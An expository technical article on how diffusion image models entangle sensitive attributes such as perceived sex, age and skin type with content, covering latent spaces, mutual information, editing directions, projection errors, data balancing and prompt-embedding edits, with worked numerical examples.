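# Separating sensitive attributes from content in diffusion models, and how entangled representations leak them

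## Diffusion models, sensitive attributes and the meaning of entanglement

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, speech or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The network forms internal vectors that represent the picture in progress, and a user can change the finished picture by changing these vectors. Doing so can also change properties the user meant to keep. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, searched a model of celebrity portraits for directions, which are vectors that change a property of the output when added to an internal vector. One direction lengthened the hair of a man in a portrait but also turned him into a woman.

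In this case, sex is the sensitive attribute, a personal property, like age or race, that the law protects or the data holder wants protected. Hair length is part of the content, which is everything in the data that the task needs other than the sensitive attribute. A representation is entangled if changing or reading one property also changes or reveals another, and disentangled if each of its parts carries information about only one property. The hair edit is an example only of changing a property. Reading one doesn't require a picture, because someone with only the internal vector may be able to infer the sex of the person in the photograph.

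### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts from a clean image x₀, which for the computer is a long list of pixel values. At step t the training procedure mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, a list of the same length filled with independent random numbers from a bell curve:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The values αₜ follow a schedule fixed in advance, falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over T steps, often a thousand. At αₜ = 0.25, for instance, the image is scaled by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. By the last step, almost nothing of the image remains.

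The network takes xₜ and t and predicts the noise, ε̂(xₜ, t). It is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a narrow middle and then expands it again, with shortcuts from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Training lowers the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. This objective uses no labels for sex or hair. The predicted noise also gives a prediction of the clean image, found by solving the mixing formula: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ.

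There are other ways to describe the same procedure. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out three (step-by-step denoising, following a gradient, and flowing along a smooth path from noise to data) and show that they share a common core. Later arguments mostly need the gradient. The score, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), is the gradient of the log density of noisy images at step t; it points in the direction in which a small change to xₜ makes it more probable most quickly. The noise prediction gives it up to a known factor, as *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) sets out:

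∇ log pₜ(xₜ) ≈ −ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − αₜ)

Removing noise therefore means moving toward more probable images, and "probable" here means probable given the training data.

To generate a picture, one draws pure noise x_T and works backward. The original method adds a little fresh noise after every step, so that one starting point can end in many different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works without the fresh noise. Their method, DDIM for short, takes the step

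xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂(xₜ, t)

Each DDIM step predicts the clean image, then adds back as much of the predicted noise as belongs to the previous noise level. DDIM was designed to speed up sampling, and it produced samples 10 to 50 times faster. Its more important effect here is that the starting noise now determines the picture. A given starting noise leads to pictures with similar high-level features whether the sampler takes many steps or few. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) makes explicit that a diffusion model has a single latent space, the space of starting noise, under DDIM but not under random sampling.

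A deterministic procedure can also run in reverse. DDIM inversion starts with a real photograph and steps upward through the noise levels to find the noise map from which the model would have generated it. The exact reverse step needs the noise prediction at xₜ, but xₜ is what the step is trying to find, so the procedure uses the prediction at the cleaner xₜ₋₁ instead. With small steps the two predictions are nearly equal, so the error is small but not zero.

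### Conditions and guidance

A text-to-image model gives the network a further input c, an encoded prompt, and the prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, t, c). Bayes' rule shows what a condition contributes. In the form that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DisDiff*, use, the score of images that satisfy c is a sum:

∇ log p(xₜ | c) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

The first term pulls toward plausible images in general, the second toward images in which c is more likely to hold. A classifier that works on noisy images can supply the second term, and the method is then called classifier guidance. Classifier-free guidance does without the classifier. It runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

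ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t, c) + w · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

At w = 0 this is the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Negative prompts usually work by replacing the empty prompt with an unwanted one, so that the same formula steers away from it. In every variant, guidance steers denoising toward or away from a condition by adding a correction to the predicted noise. A correction toward a condition favours whatever makes that condition more likely. While the picture is still mostly noise and the hair is undecided, a feminine face may make long hair more likely, so guidance toward long hair may also favour a feminine face.

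### Five things called latent

The literature uses "latent" for at least five objects. All are latent codes in the broad sense of an internal vector or feature map that represents an input or a sample, but they differ a good deal in what one can read from them.

The inverted noise map has as many numbers as the image on which the diffusion runs. Together with the model, it determines the picture up to a small inversion error, so anyone who can run the model forward can see what the picture shows. Reading an attribute directly from the noise may be harder. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, interpolated between the noise maps of two faces and obtained images that kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. Still, *There and Back Again* (2024) compared inverted maps with freshly drawn Gaussian noise in six diffusion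 models and found that the values in the inverted maps were much more correlated. In the small models that work on pixels, the outlines of the image are visible in the map itself. In larger models, they appear in the difference between the original noise and the recovered map. A noise map that looks like static may therefore still contain the attribute.

Latent diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known, add and remove noise in a smaller array, called a latent, rather than in the image's pixels. A separate autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it, produces the latent. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) explains that this reduces computation. The latent is in effect a compressed copy of the photograph, with nearly everything about the visible person still in it.

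The third object is h-space, the features at the narrowest layer of the denoising U-Net, collected over all time steps. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped these features between two generated faces without changing the noise. The apparent genders swapped, but the backgrounds stayed where they were. H-space therefore describes only part of the image, and the U-Net's skip connections carry the rest past the bottleneck.

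A text encoder turns the user's words into a vector called the prompt embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The embedding normally encodes what the user typed, including words such as "elderly" and "woman", but it can also encode information about particular images. *Be Tangential to Manifold*, for example, adjusts the embedding over 500 rounds of optimisation until it fits a given pair of images.

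### The two-part code of the diffusion autoencoder

Much of the work on separating attributes builds on the diffusion autoencoder of Preechakul and colleagues, who wanted a diffusion model with a code that people could interpret. Their model splits the code into two parts. An encoder network turns the image into the first part, a semantic code of 512 numbers with no spatial layout. These numbers rescale the feature maps at the layers of the denoising U-Net. The encoder and the U-Net train together on the usual noise-prediction error, without labels. The second part, the noise code, is computed after training by running DDIM backward on the image, conditioned on the semantic code. It should then contain only what the semantic code left out.

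To see what each code holds, Preechakul and colleagues kept the semantic code of a face and drew the noise code at random several times. This changed only small details, in strands of hair, the skin, the eyes or the mouth, while a different semantic code gave a different person. They also measured how well the codes reconstruct 30,000 celebrity portraits that were not in the model's training data, at 128 × 128 pixels. The table gives their results; SSIM measures structural similarity (1 is identical) and LPIPS measures perceptual distance (0 is identical).

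| What the decoder receives | Numbers in the code | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic code and noise code | 49,664 | 0.991 | 0.011 |
| Semantic code, random noise | 512 | 0.677 | 0.073 |
| Noise map of an ordinary DDIM model | 49,152 | 0.917 | 0.063 |

The middle row matters most for privacy. The semantic code alone has about a hundredth as many numbers as an ordinary model's full noise map, yet it produces a picture that is perceptually almost as close to the original. Shrinking the code improves privacy only by making the picture less like the original. In a shorter training run, reducing the code from 512 numbers to 64 raised the perceptual distance from 0.092 to 0.162.

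Attributes are also easy to read from the semantic code. Linear classifiers trained on it reached an average AUROC of 0.925 over the 40 attributes labelled in the CelebA-HQ portraits. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) Because this average covers attributes as different as smiling and sex, it does not show how well the code reveals sex in particular. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, trained the same architecture on medical images (CT slices of vertebrae, MRI scans, retinal photographs and chest X-rays) and used linear models to read disease and its severity from the code's 512 numbers.

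The two codes may divide the face less cleanly than some descriptions suggest. *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation* (Hwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the semantic code as holding sex, facial structure and skin type, and the noise code as holding pose, hairstyle and expression. But Preechakul and colleagues made faces smile and hair wavy by changing only the semantic code, so expression and hairstyle must be at least partly encoded there. The 512 numbers of the semantic code therefore hold both the sensitive attribute and some of the content.

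Who can obtain each of these codes depends on how it is produced. Computing a noise map requires the photograph and a copy of the model, so anyone who can compute it already has the photograph. The h-space features exist only while the network runs. The operator of a hosted service can save them, as can anyone running an open model at home, but a customer of the service sees only the finished picture. An autoencoder latent is available to anyone who stores or receives the compressed image, and they can decode it back into the image if the decoder is public. A prompt embedding is available to the service that encoded the prompt, or to anyone who downloads an embedding that another user fitted to photographs. The semantic code is the most likely to be shared outside the organization that computed it, because it is short and useful for other tasks. For example, a hospital might send a partner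 codes instead of scans, believing that 512 numbers reveal less.

### Independence and mutual information

Checking such a belief requires exact terms. Here, s denotes the sensitive attribute, y the label needed for the task, such as a disease, and z a latent code.

The code and the attribute are independent if p(z, s) = p(z) · p(s). Knowing the code then doesn't change the probability of any value of s. Hair colour and sex, for example, are not independent in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs on which much of this research relies. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) reports that 46.5% of the images show women without black hair, 29.6% men without black hair, 11.5% women with black hair and 12.4% men with black hair. Men therefore make up 42.0% of the images and people with black hair 23.9%. If hair colour and sex were independent, black-haired men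 would make up 0.420 × 0.239, or 10.0%, of the images, rather than 12.4%.

Mutual information measures how far two quantities are from independence:

I(z; s) = Σ p(z, s) · log₂ [ p(z, s) / (p(z) · p(s)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result, in bits, is zero exactly when z and s are independent. If we treat hair colour as a very crude code z, the CelebA shares give about 0.009 bits, out of the 0.98 bits needed to determine the sex label. Always guessing "female" is right for 58.0% of the images, and the best possible guess from hair colour is right for only 58.9%.

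Conditional independence asks for less: p(z, s | y) = p(z | y) · p(s | y), meaning that among people with the same task label the code gives no information about the attribute. Suppose the task is to detect black hair, and a code records whether the hair is black and nothing else. Among the black-haired it cannot distinguish men from women, so it passes. It still carries those 0.009 bits about sex, because black hair itself does. Guessing the attribute from the task label in this way is imputation, and no code that is good for the task can prevent it. What the code reveals beyond the label is conditional leakage, I(z; s | y). For a code from which one can recover the label exactly, the two add up:

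I(z; s) = I(y; s) + I(z; s | y)

Hwa and colleagues prefer the conditional version as a fairness criterion because some correlations between the attribute and the label may be benign. That is reasonable for many diseases, but deciding which correlations are benign requires a judgement about medicine or society, and the formula assumes that judgement.

Mutual information for hair colour can be calculated from four percentages, but for a code of 512 continuous numbers and a sample of a few thousand people, it can only be estimated. The most common check is a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen codes to predict the attribute. A probe that beats guessing on new people shows that the code reveals the attribute, but a failed probe is inconclusive because a stronger classifier might succeed. Papers also differ in which variables they try to make independent. Yang and colleagues minimise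 the mutual information between the parts of a code so that each part represents a different factor, but one of those parts may still represent the person's sex.

### Disclosure and unequal treatment

A code that mixes attribute and content can cause two different harms. Disclosure happens when someone learns the attribute, as when the hospital's partner trains a probe on the codes and finds out which patients are women, or roughly how old they are. Unequal treatment happens when outputs or decisions depend on the attribute. The man who asked for longer hair suffered a mild form of unequal treatment, since the editor works for women and fails for him, but nobody learned anything about him.

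A remedy for unfair decisions can leave disclosure in place, and vice versa. Hwa and colleagues point out that one can train a classifier so that its final answers meet the fairness condition while its latent codes remain as biased as before, and these codes still disclose the sensitive attribute. Conversely, a code wholly independent of sex can lead to worse diagnosis for women. Suppose a diagnostic rule uses only such a code and flags 15% of patients. Because the code is independent of sex, the rule must flag 15% of the men and 15% of the women. If 10% of the men and 20% of the women have the disease, the rule can in principle catch every sick man, but it must miss at least a quarter of the sick women.

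### What the labels record

All these quantities compare a code with a label that a person or a program assigned. In CelebA, annotators looked at a photograph and chose one of two values for sex and one of two for age, young or not, without asking the person pictured. Papers call the first label sex or gender more or less interchangeably. A probe that predicts it with high accuracy reproduces onlookers' judgments. That is bad enough for someone who would rather not be classified, but the prediction may differ from an official record or the person's own answer. The age label is cruder still, and a code that hides "young" from a probe may well reveal whether someone is nearer 45 or 75.

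Generated faces don't belong to real people, so there is no actual sex to check a label against. Haas and colleagues labelled theirs with a pretrained classifier, which extrapolates from earlier annotators' choices. *SCALEX* (2025), which studies h-space through text prompts, uses the more accurate terms "perceived gender" and "female-presenting". Race is the hardest case. Hwa and colleagues work with skin type and call it "a proxy variable for race", but skin type varies within races and overlaps between them. A code with skin type removed may therefore still contain information about race in the shape of the face.

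In medical datasets, sex and age often come from patient records, which are more reliable, but the task labels can be inaccurate. For chest X-rays, Atad and colleagues used disease labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. For spinal fractures, they counted only moderate and severe grades as positive because the labels were noisy. A test of conditional independence given disease always conditions on the recorded disease. If the software misses more sick women than sick men, the group recorded as healthy will contain extra women with visible disease, and a code that represents only disease will seem to leak sex within that group.

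## Why training ties sensitive attributes to content

A diffusion model that fits its training data well generates two properties together about as often as they occur together in the data. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) reports that in CelebA, half of the people without the label "male" have blond hair, but only about 7% of the men do. Since 58% of the images show women, about nine in ten blond people are women. A model that reproduces CelebA accurately will therefore draw a woman about nine times in ten when conditioned only on blond hair. Drawing men and women equally often would fit the data worse.

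Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, prove this for models that use classifier-free guidance and learn to generate images under any subset of the conditions. The training loss, which they write in terms of the score, is zero only if the model's images have the same distribution as the training images under each subset. For a content condition c with the sensitive attribute s left open, that distribution is

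p(x | c) = Σₛ p(x | s, c) · p_train(s | c)

Here p(x | s, c) describes what blond women or blond men look like, and p_train(s | c) is the share of women or men among the blond people in the training set. The model has to fit both accurately. A user who wants hair colour not to affect sex needs p(s) instead of p_train(s | c), and the two are equal only if sex and hair colour are independent in the data.

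### Correlated features help remove noise

The correlation affects every denoising step as well as the final proportions. The network minimizes squared error by predicting the probability-weighted average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If the face looks feminine, the network therefore predicts longer hair while the hair is still hard to make out.

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, work this out for linear denoisers. Dividing the noisy image by √αₜ gives x = x₀ + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise and σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ. The linear denoiser with the lowest error is

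D(x) = μ + K(K + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the training images, K is their covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. Nothing else about the data enters the formula. If two features covary, K has an entry that links them, and the denoiser uses each to estimate the other.

Suppose, for simplicity, that hair length and the femininity of the face are single numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.7. The formula then gives these weights for estimating the hair:

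| Noise variance σ² | Weight on the noisy hair | Weight on the noisy face | Extra error from denoising each feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 25 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 1.8% |

With little noise, the hair is visible and the face hardly affects the estimate of it. At a noise variance of 1, the face has almost half as much weight as the hair, and a denoiser that kept the two features separate would have 16% more error. Training lowers the error, so it moves the network away from keeping them separate. At very high noise, the face has even more weight relative to the hair, but using it reduces the error less because both features are nearly invisible.

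Real denoisers are approximately linear at high noise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares the scores of trained models with those of a Gaussian distribution that has the dataset's mean and covariance, and finds a close match at high noise. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, fitting a separate Gaussian to each class instead of one to the whole dataset improved the fraction of explained variance by less than 0.0025 at most noise levels.

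Correlation may also affect the order of learning. In the example, the combination in which hair and face change together has variance 1.7, and the one in which they change in opposite directions has 0.3. Wang and Pehlevan find that a linear denoiser learns each combination in a time roughly inversely proportional to the combination's variance. The denoiser would therefore learn the shared change almost six times sooner than the change that distinguishes long-haired men from long-haired women. They saw the same order in U-Nets with fully connected layers, but in convolutional U-Nets many combinations emerged at almost the same time. Since image models commonly use convolutional U-Nets, early stopping is probably not the main reason for entangled edits.

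A code might still keep sex and hair length separate if the model stores their correlation elsewhere, but some codes cannot. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves this limit for variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate an image from a short vector with independent components. If one component set the sex and another the hair length, sex and hair length would be independent in the generated images. A VAE that matches correlated data must therefore mix the two in its code. The same reasoning applies to the starting noise of DDIM, whose values are also independent.

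H-space and the semantic code of a diffusion autoencoder have no such constraint. They can hold correlated properties on separate axes, but the denoising loss doesn't favor codes that do. Rotating the semantic code changes neither the images nor the loss if the next layer undoes the rotation. The general impossibility theorem for learning separate factors without labels relies on this kind of freedom.

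### Correlations in trained models

Gaudi and colleagues tested how much the training proportions matter by training diffusion models on handwritten digits in ten colours. In one training set all combinations of digit and colour were equally common, in another some were rarer, and in a third some were missing. They then requested a digit and a colour both as a joint condition and as two separate conditions whose guidance corrections they added. Adding the corrections is valid only if digit and colour are independent given the image.

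When all combinations of digit and colour were equally common in the training data, the separate corrections gave the right digit and colour in 98% of the images. When some combinations were more common than others, this fell to 86%, though the joint condition still worked almost every time. When some combinations were missing, the success rate on the unseen pairs was 7% for the separate corrections and 33% for the joint condition. Across these three cases, a direct measure of dependence between the model's implied guesses of digit and colour rose from 0.16 to 0.30 and then 2.75. A perfect fit to the balanced data would give zero, so the 0.16 must come from imperfect training or approximations in the measurement.

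The network could keep the two properties apart. When Gaudi and colleagues added a penalty for dependence to the loss, the success rate with unequal combinations rose from 86% to 99.95%. Colours also became more varied when the only condition was the digit 4. Their entropy was 2.63 bits, compared with 1.71 for the ordinary model and 3.32 for ten equally common colours.

The same group removed every smiling man from CelebA and trained on the rest, so every smiling face in the training data was a woman's. When they strengthened the smile in generated men, models without the penalty also added long hair and earrings, while models with it strengthened the smile and kept the face masculine. This is good evidence that missing combinations can tie sex to an expression, because the experimenters created the gap. The penalty was far from a full fix. It raised the share of images that met the joint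 condition "smiling male" only from 2.5% to 8.6%.

Evidence at the scale of commercial models is necessarily less controlled. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. For each of more than two thousand social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they computed the share of images showing women, counting only images that had the word in their caption and showed either only men or only women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate about a hundred images per category.

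The share of women in the captioned images had a correlation of 0.80 with the share in the generated images, and a linear fit explained 63% to 64% of the variance. The remaining variance may come from indirect associations between words or from amplification by the model. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of a larger collection, LAION-5B, and the comparison assumes that the proportions in that collection are similar to those in the captioned images. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few categories had enough images of people the classifier did not label white.

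### Directions for hair, glasses and age

Missing or rare combinations may also explain why the edit that lengthened a man's hair also turned him into a woman. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training portraits, which include few men with long hair, but they did not test the explanation by training another model with more such men. Their method looks for the changes to a noisy image that most alter the features at the bottleneck of the U-Net. It uses no labels, so people looked at the pictures and then named the directions. "Long hair" is therefore an interpretation, and "feminine appearance" might have been an equally good name.

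Haas and colleagues instead started from labels, picking for each attribute the generated portraits that their classifier scored highest and lowest. The direction for glasses, for instance, is the average h-space code of portraits with glasses minus the average code of portraits without them. Moving along this direction also made people look older, which Haas and colleagues attribute to a correlation between age and glasses in the training data.

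Their remedy was to remove from one direction v₁ the part that lies along another direction v₂:

v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

This is a projection, and the result is perpendicular to v₂. To measure its effect, they edited 100 random portraits, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed. For the glasses edit, the average changes were:

| Attribute | Original direction | After projection |
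|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The original "glasses" direction changed the scores for age and gender about twice as much as the score for glasses. Projection nearly removed the direction's effect on gender but more than doubled its effect on hats. Projection can also weaken the intended edit. It reduced the gender direction's effect on gender from 0.66 to 0.39.

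### A worked example with two factors

A small example shows how projection can go wrong. Let each code be h = s·e₁ + c·e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Here s is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and c is 1 for long hair and −1 for short hair. Half of the people are women; 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair. The whole population is then:

| | Long hair | Short hair |
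|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 10% |
| Men | 5% | 45% |

Sex and hair have separate axes in this code, so adding 2·e₂ to the code of a short-haired man gives the code of a long-haired man. But someone who has only codes and labels must estimate the hair direction, here by subtracting the average code of short-haired people from that of long-haired people. The average of s is (40 − 5)/45 = 0.78 among long-haired people and (10 − 45)/55 = −0.64 among short-haired people, a difference of 1.41. The average of c differs by 2, so the estimated direction is (1.41, 2). Adding it to the code of a short-haired man, (−1, −1), gives (0.41, 1), which represents long hair but lies on the female side of the sex axis.

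The direction for sex has the same fault. The average of c is 0.6 for women and −0.8 for men, so the direction is (2, 1.4). Projecting it out of the hair direction takes three steps:

- The inner product is 1.41 · 2 + 2 · 1.4 = 5.63.
- The squared length of the sex direction is 2² + 1.4² = 5.96, and 5.63 / 5.96 = 0.944.
- What remains is (1.41, 2) − 0.944 · (2, 1.4) = (−0.47, 0.68).

The new direction lengthens hair and makes people more masculine. Changing the hair by the full two units requires multiplying the direction by 2.95, which changes s by −1.40. The original direction changed s by +1.41, so the projection reversed the error and hardly reduced it. The new direction is perpendicular to (2, 1.4), which mixes sex and hair, so a check that measured sex along (2, 1.4) would find no change.

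Fitting both labels jointly avoids the problem. The fit models each code as h = a + s·u + c·v, with the vectors a, u and v chosen to minimise the squared error over all the codes. This estimates the effect of hair with sex held fixed, by comparing long-haired with short-haired women, and long-haired with short-haired men. Both comparisons give (0, 2), so the fit recovers the hair axis. It recovers the sex axis in the same way.

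Projection can also work if it removes an accurate direction. Haas and colleagues adapted projection from earlier work on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. That work used the vector perpendicular to a plane separating the two classes, rather than a difference of means. In the example, the plane with the widest margin between men and women gives the direction (1, 0), and projecting this out of (1.41, 2) leaves the correct (0, 2). With noisier codes the plane would tilt, because hair would then help tell men from women.

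Even with mean differences, the overcorrection is small if the attribute being removed has a much larger effect on the code than the one being edited. If sex moved the code three times as far as hair does, the error after projection would be −0.16 instead of −1.40. That may be why the projected glasses direction hardly changed gender and age, which affect the whole face, but changed hats more than it did before projection.

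A direction can be entangled even when the model's code is not. In the example, the code has a separate axis for each property, and the mixing comes entirely from comparing groups with different shares of women. Separate axes don't prevent imputation either. Here, the hair coordinate alone is enough to impute sex correctly for 85% of the people.

Methods without labels can also mix correlated attributes. In the example, the codes vary most along a direction of about (0.71, 0.70), which changes sex and hair almost equally. Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in VAEs trained on rendered scenes in which an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. One component of the code often tracked size and angle changing together, and another tracked the smaller deviations from that joint change. The entanglement score for size and angle averaged 0.38, compared with a median of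 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs.

A linear regression trained on only 100 labelled images to predict both factors from the two components reduced the score to 0.17. When the correlation was somewhat weaker, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the uncorrelated pairs. The code therefore already contained the information about both factors, but in a mixed form. The regression sometimes failed to separate the factors when they were mixed across more than two components, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

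### What balancing the data can remove

Joint fitting corrects a direction after training. Balancing happens earlier and weights each training example by p(s) · p(c) / p(s, c), which makes s and c independent in the weighted data. In the example, each long-haired man counts 4.5 times and each short-haired woman 2.75 times, while each person in the common combinations counts less than once. The mean-difference direction for hair then becomes (0, 2). Whether balancing is enough in practice depends on why the attribute and the content are correlated.

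Sampling correlations arise from how people collect the data. Girrbach and colleagues found that people whom their classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the collection would imply. This reflects which photographs people publish and how they caption them, not who commits crimes. Balancing the data can remove such a correlation if the rare combinations are present and labelled.

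Schrouff and colleagues tested this with classifiers, not diffusion models. Each image showed a handwritten digit below a band of red or blue noise, and the classifier had to tell small digits from large ones. When colour was strongly correlated with the answer, worst-group accuracy was 38%, and a probe could identify the colour from the classifier's internal representation 99.6% of the time. After balancing the data, they found that worst-group accuracy was 84% and the probe did no better than chance.

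A classifier can discard the band's colour once it no longer helps identify the digit, but a diffusion model would keep it because it has to generate the band. Balancing the diffusion model's training data can stop the digit from determining the colour, but anyone with access to the code can still recover the colour from it.

Other correlations reflect real dependence in the world. Taller people tend to have longer feet, as Träuble and colleagues note, and age and sex influence both. Balancing can remove this dependence from a dataset too, but the data then no longer match the real population. This does no harm when editing a portrait, but it matters when generating realistic patient records. If a disease is twice as common in women, a model trained on balanced data will produce the wrong rates.

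Balancing one pair of properties leaves other correlations in place. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the digit images and correlated its position with both the digit and the colour of the band. When they balanced only digit and colour, accuracy was just 65% on test images where all three properties were independent. Balancing hair length against sex in a set of portraits may likewise leave make-up and earrings as strongly correlated with sex as before.

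In the remaining cases, the attribute is part of the content. A beard is both a facial feature and evidence of sex, and in medical images the anatomy carries demographic information. Including equal numbers of men and women in every disease group does not remove the evidence of sex from each image. Schrouff and colleagues imitated this overlap by making the colour of the band depend on both the digit and the attribute. Although they had balanced the digit and the attribute, accuracy in the worst group fell to zero on a test set without the overlap.

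Real photographs can combine all these causes. When Schrouff and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blond hair in CelebA, balancing hair color against perceived gender raised accuracy in the worst group from 31% to 67%. After balancing, a probe could still identify gender from the classifier's representation 71% of the time, down from 87%. Based on further tests, another correlated property was the likely cause, but they found no single attribute in the balanced data that could explain the remaining gender information.

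## Where attributes sit in the network and when they are fixed

In a text-to-image model, the text encoder's learned associations can affect a picture before denoising begins. Diffusion models often draw a man when the prompt asks for a dentist examining a patient, although the word "dentist" doesn't specify sex. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to isolate this gender component of the prompt embedding by projection. They remove the part of the "dentist" embedding that lies along the embedding of "man" and add the embedding of "woman". They support this step with example images but no counts.

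The subtracted part contains more than gender. Suppose that one coordinate of an embedding measures "person" and another measures masculinity, with (2, 1) for "man", (2, −1) for "woman" and (2, 0.5) for "dentist". The part of "dentist" along "man" is (1.8, 0.9). Subtracting it leaves (0.2, −0.4), which removes most of the person coordinate and pushes the masculinity coordinate below zero. Adding "woman" restores the person coordinate but gives (2.2, −1.4), which is further to the female side than "woman". The edit can therefore produce women dentists without isolating gender.

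*Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) avoids part of this problem by subtracting the embeddings of matching prompts. For each of ten professions, they compared a prompt containing a word such as "female" with the same prompt without it, then averaged the ten differences. The resulting "male" and "female" vectors were positively correlated, although they should point in opposite directions if they encoded only gender. Sambandham and Schön suggest that the shared part represents something like "human subject". It might also be the effect of adding any adjective.

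These vectors control the picture whether or not they are mixed. In FLUX.1-dev, a recent text-to-image model, carpenters became women at a steering strength of about 0.75, while nurses became men only at about 1.5. This difference fits the strong default for nurses, since all 100 nurses in a test of the same model without steering had the same perceived gender. The professions remained recognisable up to a strength of about 3.

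Associations may also appear in several places within the embedding. CLIP pads short prompts to a fixed length, and Park, Singh and colleagues found that in U-Net models the padding vectors resemble those of the actual words, with a mean similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.02 in transformer models. They did not measure gender in the padding, but editing only the word "dentist" could leave copies of its associations there.

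### From the prompt to the output

The prompt embedding enters the U-Net at several layers in every denoising step. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, compared what linear probes can read from the text encoder, the U-Net's bottleneck and the U-Net's output. Their prompts were 1,000 nouns for common objects, such as "bear". People had rated each object from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, for instance whether it is dangerous. The researchers generated 50 samples for each noun and recorded the features at each stage. They then trained a regression for each attribute on 800 nouns to predict the ratings of the other 200.

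The probes' error was lowest at the end of the text encoder. In every denoising step, it was lower at the bottleneck than at the output. Even so, 99.74% of the probes on the final output did significantly better than chance.

Braunstein and colleagues also compared the attributes in pairs. They counted two attributes as entangled in the model if their regression weights were significantly similar or opposite, and as entangled for people if the attributes' ratings were significantly similar or opposite.

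| Stage | Entangled only in the model | Entangled only for people | Model and people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

Since the human ratings are the same in each row, the share of pairs entangled in the model must rise by about 44 percentage points from the text encoder to the output. Part of this increase may come from the test. Before fitting the regressions, the researchers compressed the text encoder's features to about 120 numbers and the output's to between 1,550 and 1,950. Chance similarities are smaller between longer vectors, so a pair needed a similarity of roughly 0.15 to count as entangled in the text encoder, but only about 0.04 at the output.

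The results may not carry over to sensitive attributes either. Few objects have a gender, and the probe for "is it a specific gender?" failed the significance test in at least one of the five splits of the data. The ratings also describe the noun rather than a particular picture, which favours the text encoder. With the prompt "a doctor", the embedding is the same for every sample, but one picture may show a man and the next a woman. The embedding can only determine how likely each is, so identifying the gender shown in a particular sample requires features that also depend on the noise.

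### Reading and changing h-space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh drew attention to such features in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022). They gave the bottleneck features the name h-space and edited images by adding a vector Δh to them. In each DDIM step, they applied this shift when estimating the clean image but not when adding noise back:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀(h + Δh) + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂(h)

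Haas and colleagues found that this asymmetric step makes edits stronger, but that editing also works without it.

H-space became popular because its directions are reusable. According to the summary in *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024), the original work found that the same vector has the same effect on different images and at different time steps, and that scaling the vector scales the change. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) checked the first two properties by averaging a direction over 20 random samples, and then over time steps as well. The averaged directions edited photographs almost exactly as the originals did, though the comparison shows only two edits.

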